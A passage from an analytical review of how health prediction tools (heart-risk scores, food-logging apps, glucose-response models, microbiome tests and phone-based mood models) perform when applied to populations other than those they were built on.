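A heart-risk score can be inaccurate in parts of the country where it was developed. Jiang and colleagues followed 3,347 Uyghur and Kazakh adults aged 40 to 74 in two rural counties of Xinjiang. Within five years, 137 men and 149 women had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. The researchers compared these numbers with predictions from the PCE, the general Framingham score and China-PAR, a score developed in Chinese cohorts.

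| | Average predicted risk, men | Average predicted risk, women |
|---|---|---|
| PCE | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| General Framingham score | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| China-PAR | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| What happened | 9.1% | 8.4% |

China-PAR and Framingham were close for men, but all three scores underestimated women's risk. The PCE missed 70% of the women's cases, Framingham 51% and China-PAR 23%. All three predicted a much lower risk for women than for men, but in these villages women's risk was nearly as high as men's. Framingham underestimated women's risk even though it is designed to predict more kinds of disease than the researchers counted, which should have made its estimates too high.

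With a treatment threshold of 5% risk over five years, the PCE would select 17% of the women, Framingham 29% and China-PAR 54%.

Recalibration improved predictions slightly for men but made them worse for women. Jiang and colleagues replaced the average risk factors and disease rates in the PCE and China-PAR with local ones, but kept the weights. For women, a statistic that grows as predictions and outcomes diverge rose from 86 to 93 for the PCE and from 13.5 to 26 for China-PAR. The researchers describe the PCE as improved but still poor, which is generous given that its predictions for women got worse. Both recalibrated scores predicted too much disease among the women with the highest risks. This suggests that some of the weights don't suit these women, although 149 cases are too few to show which ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that none of the three scores was suitable for direct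 use in this population, even after recalibration.

### Chinese, Malay and Indian adults in Singapore

The best test of recalibration uses one group of people to adjust the score and another to check it. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the PCE in one Singaporean cohort, separately for men and women in each of three ethnic groups, and tested it in another. They also tested SCORE2 Asia-Pacific and a Framingham score that Singapore had already adjusted to local disease rates.

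All three scores ranked people by risk reasonably well, with C-indices between 0.728 and 0.811 across the two cohorts. The C-indices for single groups varied more, from 0.649 for SCORE2 Asia-Pacific in Indian men to 0.942 for the local Framingham score in Chinese women.

The original PCE had overestimated risk in Chinese and Malay adults. The recalibrated version did better, but substantial errors remained in the second cohort:

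| Group | Observed cases | Predicted cases | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 125 | 163 | 0.77 |
| Chinese women | 50 | 75 | 0.67 |
| Malay men | 233 | 239 | 0.97 |
| Malay women | 151 | 112 | 1.35 |
| Indian men | 208 | 202 | 1.03 |
| Indian women | 110 | 115 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 880 | 906 | 0.97 |

The total is off by only 3%, but the score predicted 50% more cases than occurred in Chinese women and 25% fewer than occurred in Malay women. These people all live in one city-state, so a score that is accurate for the country as a whole can still be wrong for a large part of its population. Lim and colleagues suggest that differences between the cohorts may be partly responsible. People in the second cohort were older, with an average age of 58 compared with 45 in the first, and were more likely to have diabetes or high blood pressure.

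SCORE2 Asia-Pacific performed satisfactorily in an earlier test on a multi-ethnic Singaporean cohort, but that test did not look at ethnic groups separately. Lim and colleagues found that the score worked well for Indians but overestimated risk in Chinese adults, with a calibration-in-the-large between −0.570 and −1.185, which means its predictions were about 1.8 to 3.3 times too high. For Malays, it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. The researchers think the scores may have performed differently because SCORE2 Asia-Pacific applies one adjustment to every country it classes as low-risk, while the other two use local disease rates for each sex and ethnic group. They treat ethnicity as a proxy for social and environmental conditions, and whether a score should include it at all is a separate question.

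All three scores were still useful despite their poor calibration. At treatment thresholds between 5% and 20%, using any of them to decide whom to treat would have done more good than treating everybody or nobody. The recalibrated PCE did best.

### What a study of heart-attack patients can show

In spring 2026, a team from several Indian institutions reported that popular risk scores fail to identify most Indians who go on to have a heart attack. For 4,975 patients aged 40 to 79 admitted with a first heart attack, the team calculated five scores using health data from before the attack. According to Rediff's *Heart Disease Risk Calculators Inadequate for Indian Population, Study Finds* (2026), the PCE rated only 12.3% of them as high-risk, and some of the other scores about 20%. PREVENT separated patients more clearly into low, moderate and high risk, but it also missed many of them.

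Mohit Gupta, a cardiologist on the team, told reporters that these patients should have counted as high-risk, "especially since they went on to have a heart attack". But having a heart attack doesn't show that a patient's risk was high. Most people have a low or moderate risk, so they can account for most heart attacks even when every prediction is correct.

The earlier worked example shows how little we can learn about calibration from the Indian figures. In the home population, where the model is perfectly calibrated, 150 people fall ill and only 30 of them have a predicted risk above 20%. A doctor who used 20% as the cut-off for high risk would miss 80% of future patients. The model flags 15 of the 75 people who fall ill where the true odds are half the predicted odds, and 60 of 300 where they are double. It flags 20% of future patients in all three populations, so a study of patients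 alone could not show whether the model overestimated risk, underestimated it or got it right.

To measure calibration, the researchers would also need people with the same scores who did not have a heart attack. A hospital sample also leaves out people who died before they reached the hospital and those whose doctors recognised a high risk and prevented the attack with medication. The study can show how many of these patients each score would have flagged at a given cut-off, and how the scores compare on the same people, which is useful to a clinic choosing a threshold. Missed cases are not specific to India. Tang and Gao (2026) write in *Seeing the invisible* that current risk equations in general miss many cardiovascular events in people they class as low-risk.

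The scores may still underestimate risk in India. In Singapore, Lim and colleagues found that the original PCE overestimated risk for Chinese and Malay adults but not for Indians. This suggests that Indians there have a higher risk than their neighbours with similar readings. It does not show that the PCE would underestimate risk in Delhi, where diet, air and medical care are different. Testing that would require a study that follows healthy people in India until some of them fall ill.

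### PREVENT and SCORE2 in 6.4 million people

Most of the failures above involve older formulas, and newer ones may do better. In 2026 Neuen, Major, Grams and colleagues published a multinational validation of PREVENT and SCORE2 in 6.4 million people. *An international study validates two of the leading cardiovascular risk prediction tools*, a news item from the Spanish research institute IRBLleida, reports that the results support using both scores across diverse clinical settings. The team also worked out scaling factors that let PREVENT predict risk over one to nine years, which would make it easier to test in populations without a decade of follow-up.

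The multinational results are a much larger body of evidence than any of the Asian studies, and they are a good reason not to assume PREVENT shares the coronary Framingham score's fourfold or fivefold error. PREVENT is decades newer and draws on data from far more people. The commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* also cites these results as support for PREVENT's performance outside the United States, but adds that anyone adopting it should still consider local guidelines and treatment thresholds.

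Even so, a health ministry deciding whether to adopt PREVENT needs the O/E for its own men and women, because a good overall result can hide large errors in particular groups. In Singapore, a score whose total was 3% off was 49% too high for Chinese women, and a version of SCORE2 that had looked satisfactory in a mixed cohort was badly wrong for the country's largest ethnic group. A study of millions can supply the O/E a ministry needs only if it includes enough people from that ministry's country.

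### How much of the error comes from diet and habits?

Several factors besides way of life can produce these errors, and some have large effects, so the results are not a reliable measure of how differently people live.

A score's measured error depends partly on what researchers count as disease. Yang and colleagues applied two definitions to the same participants. The narrow one, which the WHO team had used to build its original models, gave 3,835 cases of coronary disease in women. The broad one, which also includes non-fatal angina, gave 24,403. With stroke included, the totals were 42,919 under the narrow definition and 58,035 under the broad one. A model that predicted the right number of cases under the narrow definition would therefore seem to miss 26% of them under the broad one, even if the women lived in exactly the same way. The difference in definitions may also partly explain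 why another Chinese study, which used a narrower definition, found that the WHO charts overestimated risk.

Populations do differ in the balance between stroke and heart disease. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of long-term studies in which Asians had about three fatal strokes for every two deaths from coronary disease, compared with one for every three in Western populations. This would help explain why the coronary Framingham score predicted far too many cases in China and South Korea, while the PCE, which include stroke, did not consistently overpredict. Diet probably contributes to the pattern, but so do the treatment of high blood pressure and other factors.

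Treatment can also change during a study. Jiang and colleagues describe a Malaysian cohort in which the PCE overestimated risk while the share of patients taking cholesterol-lowering statins rose from 9.7% to 63.7% in ten years. If statins prevented a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, and every patient had taken them from the first day, otherwise correct predictions would be a third too high. Statins alone could therefore explain a substantial error, but not predictions two or three times too high, like some of those for Chinese Singaporeans.

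The effect of poor access to care is harder to judge because it can either raise or lower the number of recorded cases. Jiang and colleagues report that few people in rural Xinjiang know they have high blood pressure or abnormal cholesterol, or get effective treatment for it. This raises their true risk. But people who live far from a hospital, or cannot afford one, may have heart attacks and strokes that nobody records. Yang and colleagues counted only cases treated in hospital, and warn that poorer participants may have delayed going. In such a population, a score that predicts too few cases could look well calibrated because the records miss about as many.

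Diet and habits account for some of the remaining error, but the score already captures part of their effect. If salty food raises a man's blood pressure, for example, the score includes the higher reading. Only harm that isn't reflected in his blood pressure, cholesterol or the score's other inputs can make the prediction wrong. The threefold difference in stroke between Harbin and Wuzhong might be partly due to the north's salty cooking, but it might also reflect cold winters, air pollution or a greater readiness to admit people with mild strokes to hospital.

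To separate these causes, researchers would need to define disease the same way everywhere, record treatment throughout the study and measure what people eat. They could then check how much adding diet to the model narrows the gap between predicted and observed cases. None of these validation studies did this. China-PAR instead uses region as a predictor, along with urban or rural residence for men. This can improve the predictions, but it can't show whether food, air quality or hospital care explains the differences between regions.

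## What goes wrong when the food is different?

A heart-risk score reflects diet only indirectly, through readings such as blood pressure and cholesterol. A food app analyzes the meal itself, and the wrong baseline can cause errors when it identifies the dish, estimates the portion or looks up the nutrients. Some systems also predict how much the meal will raise the user's blood glucose.

Errors at successive steps multiply. Suppose a bowl of home-made noodle soup weighs 600 g and contains 90 kcal per 100 g, or 540 kcal. If the app mistakes it for a soup with 70 kcal per 100 g and estimates the weight at 450 g, it logs 315 kcal. Two errors of about a quarter each have cut the total by 42%. If the app had instead estimated 770 g, the total would have been almost right, so an accurate total doesn't prove that every step worked.

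### Recognising the dish

Some photo models learn from narrow sets of pictures. Nutrition5k, a public training set of about 5,000 dishes, concentrates on Western food and leaves out Asian, African and Middle Eastern cooking, according to *Multimodal ML* (2025). *NutriVision* (2026) describes a nutrition model trained and tested only on this set. The model's developers make no claim about other cuisines, and they expect the part that uses ingredient names to work less well on Chinese food, which has denser plates, more rice and noodles, and different combinations of ingredients.

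General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text were probably trained on a much wider range of food, but they can still confuse one cuisine with another. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models on 4,870 questions covering 18 regions. Models that scored above 94% on standard multiple-choice questions scored at most 56% when they had to match a dish to the right Chinese regional cuisine. Both kinds of question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored 7 to 18 percentage points higher when given only a dish's name than when given only its picture, so they seem to have information about these cuisines that they can't always apply to a photo.

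Identifying a dish's region matters for counting calories only when cooks in different regions make the same-looking dish with different amounts of oil, sugar or meat. Mistaking one food for another is more serious. *Thought-For-Food* (2025) reports that small open models answered only 31% to 51% of questions about Indian food correctly, partly because the ones that accept images mistook some Indian dishes for Western ones. Further training on Indian food nearly doubled one model's score, which suggests that missing training examples were a large part of the problem. These models had roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how the largest models now available would perform.

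Commercial apps could already recognise many Asian foods in 2024. *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging* (2024), a University of Sydney study, tested seven apps on photographs of 22 foods and drinks with 39 components in total. MyFitnessPal identified 97% of the components, Fastic 92%, HealthifyMe 90%, and Lose It! and FatSecret 46% each.

The scoring was generous to apps that named a dish correctly. An app that labelled a picture "bibimbap", a Korean rice dish, got credit for all six main components in the researchers' recipe, even if it identified none of them separately. This is a fair test of recognition, but it doesn't show whether the app can estimate how much rice is in the pictured bowl.

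### Portions and hidden ingredients

Four of the seven apps also estimated energy from the photo, but they did much worse at this. According to the Sydney researchers, the apps failed to identify the separate components of beef pho and pearl milk tea, and underestimated the energy in Asian mixed dishes by up to 76%.

The apps also misjudged Western mixed dishes. Foodvisor underestimated eggs on buttered toast by 73%, and MyFitnessPal by 35% because it missed the butter. Only one of the four apps identified the components of spaghetti bolognese. The researchers judged that the apps generally had more difficulty with the Asian dishes, but tested only four of those and three Western ones. That is too few to separate the effect of the cuisine from the difficulty of photographing any mixed dish. The apps have also changed a good deal since 2024.

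A newer test found large errors even without a change of cuisine. In July 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) presented results for MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet on 102 meals from a research kitchen that weighs ingredients to a tenth of a gram. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) reports that meals averaged 918 kcal and that the apps' average errors ranged from about 250 to nearly 345 kcal per meal. All four underestimated fat by about 30 g, which at 9 kcal per gram is about 270 kcal, most of the shortfall. The apps estimated carbohydrate more accurately, and two made no significant error on it.

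The NIH researchers did not compare cuisines, but their results suggest that unfamiliar food would cause the largest errors when it contains a lot of hidden fat. A photo of a bowl of rice doesn't show the ghee stirred into it, so the apps have to assume a typical amount of fat. If they assume too little even for meals from an American research kitchen, they will probably underestimate the fat by more in a cuisine where cooks use more oil, and by less in one that relies on steaming.

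*Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* (Nakagawa and Yamamoto, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, testing Anthropic's Claude models on 691 photos of Japanese meals and 1,463 of American ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's energy estimates followed the reference values about equally well in both countries, with an R² (the share of the variation that the estimates account for) of 0.480 for the Japanese meals and 0.470 for the American ones. Its protein estimates were much worse for the Japanese meals, with an R² of 0.411 compared with 0.606. The paper attributes this to dishes such as tofu in brown broth and layered curry rice, where the proportions of the ingredients are hard to see.

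The comparison has two weaknesses. Dietitians calculated the reference values for the Japanese meals, whereas the American values came from food records, so the two sets may differ in quality. Like the C-index, R² doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, and Nakagawa and Yamamoto acknowledge that they did not test for this.

They think portion size is the main source of error, because the model's energy estimates usually matched its own figures for protein, fat and carbohydrate. I don't find this convincing, because a model that had mistaken the dish for something else could also produce consistent figures.

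Salt was hard to estimate with every model and set of pictures, with median errors between 34% and 64%, because soy sauce or stock looks much the same whether it is mild or very salty. For someone with high blood pressure, salt could be the most important number in the log.

The Sydney researchers note that apps may miss some foods when several mixed dishes are on the table, as is common in Asian, Mediterranean and Middle Eastern meals. Even if an app detects every food, a photo taken before the meal can't show who ate what when four people share the dishes.

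### Looking up the nutrients

With manual logging, the app doesn't have to recognise a photo, but the user still has to find a suitable entry and portion. To test this step, the Sydney researchers had dietitians write three-day menus for a Western diet, an Asian diet and a diet that followed Australian guidelines. They entered all three into 16 apps and compared the average daily energy with the figures from Australian dietary software.

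| Menu | Average error per day | 95% confidence interval | Apps that erred in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1,040 kJ too high (about 250 kcal) | 544 to 1,537 kJ too high | 14 of 16 |
| Asian | 1,520 kJ too low (about 360 kcal) | 874 to 2,165 kJ too low | 13 of 16 |
| Australian guidelines | 944 kJ too low (about 225 kcal) | 762 to 1,126 kJ too low | 16 of 16 |

The results for the Western and Asian menus differed sharply, but every app also underestimated the guideline menu, so an unfamiliar cuisine can't be the only reason for a low total. The results also come from only one menu per diet.

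There is still good reason to expect errors with Asian food, because most popular apps use the US Department of Agriculture's food database, which has relatively few Asian entries. A user may have to choose a frozen meal or takeaway as the nearest match. Portion options can be just as limited. An app might offer pad thai only as one standard takeaway box. But the benchmark had the same gaps. When the Australian software lacked a recipe, the researchers took one from a supermarket or a food blog, and for some missing foods they used the American database. Part of the discrepancy for the Asian menu may therefore come from the apps and the benchmark using different recipes.

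The direction of the error also varies. The Sydney researchers cite a test in Japan in which MyFitnessPal overestimated energy and another in the Philippines in which the app underestimated it. As with heart-risk scores, a single correction for "Asian" users would make some of them worse off.

Some errors are unrelated to cuisine. Fastic overstated sodium per unit of energy by a factor of more than 34 for all three menus, and Fitbit overstated iron by a factor of more than 20. Errors that large on every menu look like faults in the database or the units, which the developers could correct without information about local diets.

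Language models may help where food databases have gaps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, gave nine models the names of 299 common Chinese foods, without a photo or a database, and asked for the nutrients in 100 g of each. They compared the answers with the official Chinese food table, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Every model scored at least 0.94 for energy, but the average scores were much lower for iron (0.60), zinc (0.53) and vitamin A (0.49), nutrients that many Chinese children don't get enough of.

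The same weakness appeared in a similar test on 194 American foods, cited by Cao and colleagues, in which models did well on energy and most macronutrients but worse on several vitamins and minerals. Models can also agree well with reference values on average and still make large errors on single foods. For the best-ranked model, 95% of the energy errors fell between about 58 kcal too low and 56 kcal too high per 100 g. For a 300 g serving, that could mean an error of about 170 kcal.

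More than half of the 299 foods were vegetables, cereals, fruit, meat or seafood, whose nutrients can be estimated almost entirely from their names. The nutrients in a home-cooked stew, however, depend on the recipe. Even so, these results and those from CulturalMenuBench suggest a simple improvement. When an app has low confidence in its analysis of a photo, it could ask the user what the dish is called and how the cook made it.

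Another option is to keep food recognition separate from the nutrient data. The app in *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* uses a model to identify the food in a photo, then calculates its nutrients from a database that combines American entries with local ones from Singapore's Health Promotion Board. A developer could add a country's nutrient data to such an app without retraining the recognition model. This would not help with ingredients that aren't visible in the photo.

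None of these calorie tests included a separate set of African dishes, so they provide no estimate of the error for a user in Lagos or Addis Ababa.

### Predicting the rise in blood glucose

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor worn on the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes, lets researchers measure what a meal actually did. They usually summarise the response over two hours as an area:

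response = ∫ max(G(t) − G(0), 0) dt, from t = 0 to 120 minutes

G(0) is the glucose level at the start of the meal and G(t) is the level t minutes later. If glucose climbs steadily from 90 to 150 mg/dL in the first hour and falls steadily back in the second, the area is a triangle 120 minutes wide and 60 mg/dL high, or 3,600 mg/dL × minutes. A response model is trained to predict this number from facts about the meal and the person, such as nutrients, recent glucose readings, age and sometimes gut bacteria.

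In *Model of personalized postprandial glycemic response to food*, Mendes-Soares, Raveh-Sadka and colleagues (2019) tested an Israeli model of this kind on 327 people in the US Midwest. The participants wore a sensor for six days, logged their meals and gave a stool sample. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.596 with the measured responses, compared with 0.395 for carbohydrate content alone and 0.336 for calories alone. Retraining the model on meals from both countries raised the correlation to 0.618.

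Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that each model accounts for, which is 16% for carbohydrate alone, 36% for the Israeli model and 38% for the retrained one. In this case, using a good model from elsewhere mattered much more than adding local data. But a correlation has the same limitation as R². The Midwest is also a fairly easy test, since a model that works there could still fail where most people eat rice three times a day.

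Even a perfect food log would not remove the differences between populations. *Greater Glycaemic Response to an Oral Glucose Load* reports that healthy, lean and active young Chinese adults had a larger rise in blood glucose than matched Caucasians after taking glucose by mouth. Both groups took only glucose, so a model that used only nutrients would not have predicted the difference.

India could be a much harder test. In *Use of Machine Learning to Predict Individual Postprandial Glycemic Responses to Food*, Choudhry and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet studied these responses in people living in India, although more than 100 million of them have diabetes. They expected differences because Indian diets contain more carbohydrate, especially white rice and refined wheat, and because diabetes tends to start earlier and at a lower body weight. Their study recruits people with type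 2 diabetes at 14 clinics around the country. Participants wear a sensor for 14 days while eating standardised vegetarian breakfasts as well as their usual food. They also need a suitable smartphone and functional English, so a model built on their data would still need to be tested among Indians who lack either.

Newer models can work without the stool sample. *GlucoFM* (Metwally and Li, 2026) describes a Google model that predicts the two-hour glucose curve from earlier sensor readings, the meal's nutrients, fasting glucose, body-mass index and diabetes status. In a test on 874 meals eaten by 34 people, its average error was 21.9 mg/dL, compared with 22.9 for the best competing model and 27.7 for predicting the average response. The improvement over the best competitor is small, and 34 people can't represent many cuisines.

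Metwally and Li also tested the model's summaries of glucose records on other tasks, such as detecting insulin resistance, in four groups of people, including one from Shanghai. Combining several days of data improved most predictions. The main exception was insulin resistance in the Shanghai group. The researchers call their training population modest and plan to use a larger, more diverse one.

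### Where GluFormer's outside cohorts came from

GluFormer has been tested more widely. In *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults in Israel, most of them without diabetes. An earlier version of the paper, *From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2024), explains the method in detail. The researchers rounded each reading to one of 460 levels and trained the model to predict the next level from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. As with SensorFM, the trained model turns a person's record into a list of numbers, here 1,024, and a simple formula uses them to make predictions.

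The researchers then used 19 outside cohorts, with 6,044 people in all. The earlier paper lists where each came from:

| Country | Cohorts | People | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 | 3,223 | 53% |
| United States | 7 | 1,662 | 27% |
| Spain | 2 | 788 | 13% |
| Australia | 1 | 264 | 4% |
| China | 1 | 107 | 2% |

So "outside" means from another study, and more than half of these people lived in the same country as the training group. The Chinese participants all had type 2 diabetes. No cohort came from India, South-East Asia, Africa or Latin America.

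The best result came from Spain, where 580 adults wore a sensor briefly and researchers followed them for a median of 11 years. The quarter with the highest GluFormer scores included 66% of the people who developed diabetes, and the lowest quarter included 7%. HbA1c blood tests did not separate the groups clearly. Only 42 people developed diabetes, so these percentages are rather uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

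For each outside cohort, including Spain's, the researchers refitted the final formula to local data and tested it on people they had left out of the fit. Their results show that GluFormer's summary of a glucose record remains informative abroad, but not that a formula fitted in Tel Aviv would give a patient in Shanghai the right number.

When asked to continue a person's glucose record, the model reproduced average levels well, but it also estimated short-term variability less accurately in several of the outside cohorts. Meals cause many of the short-term swings in glucose, so one would expect differences in diet to affect this variability.

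A separate version of GluFormer uses meal data. In Israeli participants, adding the food log raised the correlation between predicted and actual glucose curves from 0.22 to 0.5. Lutsker and colleagues argue that describing food by its nutrients should help the model cope with other cuisines. This is sensible, because a model that receives only "60 g of carbohydrate" doesn't need to have been trained on injera or idli. But the number of grams still has to be right, so errors from the photo and the food table still affect the prediction.

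Some Israeli eating habits are also built into this version. The researchers sorted nutrients into bins based on what their participants ate, and the top bin for carbohydrate runs from 177 to 608 g. A labourer's very large plate of rice and one three times its size could both fall in that bin and give the model the same input. The model's eight nutrients don't include fibre. The researchers also removed days with fewer than three logged meals, which could exclude people who normally eat twice a day or are fasting for Ramadan. Fixing these choices would mean retraining the meal version on different data, but not changing the whole model.

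### From a wrong total to wrong advice

The average error for the Asian menu in the Sydney test was about 360 kcal a day. If someone wants to eat 500 kcal a day less than they burn, an app that undercounts their food by 360 kcal would show them meeting that target when their real deficit was only 140 kcal. The user might conclude that the diet doesn't work, or that they have an unusually slow metabolism.

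An app with a constant error could still show whether someone was eating more or less than last month, but the NIH test found that the photo apps were inconsistent from meal to meal for everything except carbohydrate. epocrates advises doctors to treat the intake a photo app reports as a minimum. That is reasonable for photos, but it would be wrong for many manual logs of a Western diet, because the Sydney apps tended to overestimate intake from those.

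The danger is more immediate for people who use carbohydrate counts to work out their insulin dose. The Sydney researchers warn that apps overestimated the share of energy from carbohydrate in the Asian menu, by about 7 percentage points on average, and that this could lead to dangerously low blood glucose. But the apps also underestimated total energy, which has the opposite effect. A diet of 8,000 kJ a day with half its energy from carbohydrate contains about 235 g of carbohydrate. An app with the average errors would log this as 6,480 kJ with 57% from carbohydrate, or about 217 g, and the patient would take slightly too little insulin. The error from a single app could be much larger in either direction, because Fastic overestimated the carbohydrate share by more than 20 points and Lose It! underestimated it by 17.

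### Gut bacteria in 14 districts of one province

Some diet advice also depends on a person's gut microbiota, the community of bacteria in the intestine. Companies already sell microbiota tests, but *Precision Nutrition and the Microbiome Part II* (Mills, Lane and colleagues, 2019) reported that scientists were still struggling to define a healthy microbiota. A popular candidate measure was the ratio between two large groups of bacteria, Firmicutes and Bacteroidetes. Early work found a higher ratio in people with obesity, but some later studies found a lower ratio or no difference, while others again found a higher one.

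The Guangdong Gut Microbiome Project, in southern China, shows how local a normal range may have to be. Its researchers sampled 7,009 people from randomly chosen households in 14 districts. Their paper, *Linking gut microbiota, metabolic syndrome and economic status*, reports that district explained almost five times as much of the variation in gut bacteria as age did. The researchers could accurately tell from the bacteria alone whether someone lived in a particular district. Levels of the bacteria associated with metabolic disease differed more between districts than between sick and healthy people, and disease models built in one district failed in others.

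A factor that explains five times as much as age could still explain only a small share if age explains very little. The failure of the models is stronger evidence, especially since one project profiled all the samples with the same kind of genetic sequencing. All the participants lived in one province, so a reference range for "Chinese people" would hide much of the difference.

An invented example shows how this can happen. In one district, a bacterium makes up 5% of the gut population in healthy people and 8% in people with diabetes. In the next district, where people eat more of a fibre that the bacterium feeds on, the figures are 9% and 12%. A cut-off of 6.5% works well in the first district but would flag nearly everyone in the second. The bacterium is still more common in people with diabetes there, so a local cut-off of 10.5% would distinguish them from healthy people.

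Diet is a plausible cause of at least part of the real variation. *Diet Mediate the Impact of Host Habitat on Gut Microbiome*, based on 3,224 healthy people in 15 Chinese provinces, concludes that where people live affects their gut bacteria partly through what they eat. *Chinese gut microbiota and its associations with staple food type* also links the bacteria to ethnicity and urbanisation, so adjusting for diet alone may not be enough.

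The Guangdong researchers had more success when they combined all the districts. They looked for bacteria associated with metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure, high blood glucose and a large waist, and built an index from those that showed a consistent pattern. The index was higher in people with the syndrome regardless of where they lived. They also report similarities with findings from Western populations. This suggests that some links between gut bacteria and disease are general, but that a model trained in one place can't be used to separate them from local ones. A consistent difference between people with and without a disease doesn't mean that one cut-off would work everywhere. In the invented example, too, people with diabetes have more of the bacterium than healthy people in both districts.

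### Why glucose models have transferred better

Part of the reason is biological. Carbohydrate raises blood glucose in every population, though by different amounts, so a model that uses nutrients and recent glucose readings is based on a stable relationship. Gut bacteria are less directly linked to the disease, and they change with diet and surroundings whether or not someone is ill. A photo also gives the app only indirect evidence of a dish's nutrients, because dishes that look the same can differ in nutrients depending on the cook.

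Glucose models are also much easier to adapt than heart-risk models. Researchers may wait ten years to learn whether a heart-risk prediction was right, but they can check a glucose prediction with a sensor two hours after a meal. In the GlucoFM test, 34 people supplied data on 874 meals, or about 26 each. A health service could collect a useful local data set within a few weeks if it could get people to log their food accurately. It could check photo apps even faster by weighing the ingredients of a few hundred local meals.

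But the glucose models have also had easier tests than the disease model, which the Guangdong researchers took from one district and applied in another. Lutsker and colleagues refitted GluFormer's final formula in each cohort. Mendes-Soares and colleagues tested the Israeli model without refitting it but reported a correlation, which a constant error does not affect. A comparable test would apply a glucose model fitted in Israel, unchanged, to ordinary meals in Delhi or Guangzhou and measure its error in mg/dL.

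## Can a watch or phone read activity and mood in a country it has not seen?

Phone-sensing researchers have fitted models in one country and tested them in another, which has not yet been done for glucose models. Most of the evidence comes from one project. Between September and November 2020, students at eight universities installed an Android app that recorded movement, location, nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, screen use and the types of app they opened. About 20 times a day, it also asked what they were doing, where they were, who they were with and how they felt.

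*Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 329,974 of these reports from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the UK. Two later studies used the data from five of the countries to recognise what students were doing and who they were with. All three studies draw on many of the same students in the same autumn, when every university except the Chinese one was teaching remotely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate projects would be.

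### Mood in eight countries

Students rated their mood on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to two classes, positive and negative. They counted neutral moods as positive because a health app mainly needs to detect low moods. They summarised the phone data from the ten minutes around each report in 105 numbers. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two classes apart.

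The comparisons varied where the training data came from and whether they included anything from the students in the test:

- For a country-specific model, the researchers trained on some students in a country and tested on others in the same country.
- For a country-agnostic model, they trained on one or more countries and tested on students somewhere else.
- For a partially personalised version of either, they added half of each tested student's own reports to the training data and tested on the other half.

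Partially personalised country-specific models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.98. When the rest of the training data came from a single foreign country, the average fell to between 0.66 and 0.73. The results without personal data make it much less clear that mood models perform badly in a new country.

| Country | Students | Own country, no personal data | Other seven countries, no personal data | Own country, some personal data |
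|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 24 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| India | 39 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Italy | 240 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Mexico | 20 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Mongolia | 214 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Paraguay | 28 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| UK | 72 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Without personal data, models trained in the student's own country did no better than chance on average, and neither did models trained in the other seven countries. Models trained in a single foreign country averaged between 0.46 and 0.55. The upper figure, for the Chinese model, seems to be an error, since the seven scores behind it average 0.50. These scores can't show whether geography matters, because a model that can't detect the mood of a new student in Italy has no accuracy to lose when it is used in Mongolia. The scores for single countries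 are also very uncertain, because each test used about a fifth of a country's students, which in Mexico means four people.

The drop in the partially personalised models, from an average AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.69, is harder to explain. If data from other Italians barely help a model predict an Italian student's mood, replacing them with data from Mongolians should do little harm. Perhaps local data become useful only once the model also has some of the student's own reports. Or the foreign data may have outnumbered the personal data so heavily that the personal data had little influence. The 39 Indian students sent only 4,233 reports in total, compared with 151,342 from Italy. Meegahapola and colleagues kept the training set the same size with and without personal data, but they don't say whether the share of personal data was the same with local and foreign training data. An experiment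 that kept this share equal could separate the two explanations.

Some results suggest that data from one country is useful in similar countries. With partial personalisation, the Italian model scored 0.78 in the UK and 0.76 in Denmark, but no more than 0.70 in any country outside Europe. A model for the three European countries together scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for all eight countries and 0.79 for China, India and Mongolia. When the researchers gave each country equal weight, the European model's lead over the eight-country model fell from 0.06 to 0.05. The researchers suggest that students have similar routines across the European countries, while student life differs among the three Asian countries. The pandemic may also have contributed, because Chinese students were attending classes in person while Indian and Mongolian students were at home.

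The phone's clues to mood differed between countries. In the UK, students were alone in 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones, so solitude was a sign of low mood. In China and Denmark, they were alone more often when they felt good. In Mongolia, students were at home for 90% of their positive reports but only 67% of their negative ones. An app that treated a day alone at home as a warning of low mood would have had some basis in the UK, but in Mongolia it would have been wrong to count being at home as a sign of low mood.

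### Do shared users inflate the high scores?

The partially personalised models were trained and tested on data from the same students. This approximates an app that someone has used for a few weeks, provided the training data come from earlier weeks. Meegahapola and colleagues say they chose half of each student's reports to balance the mood classes, and do not mention ordering them by date. Reports came as often as every 30 minutes, so the model could train on a student's reports from two and four o'clock and be tested on the one from three, when the student was probably in the same room and the same mood.

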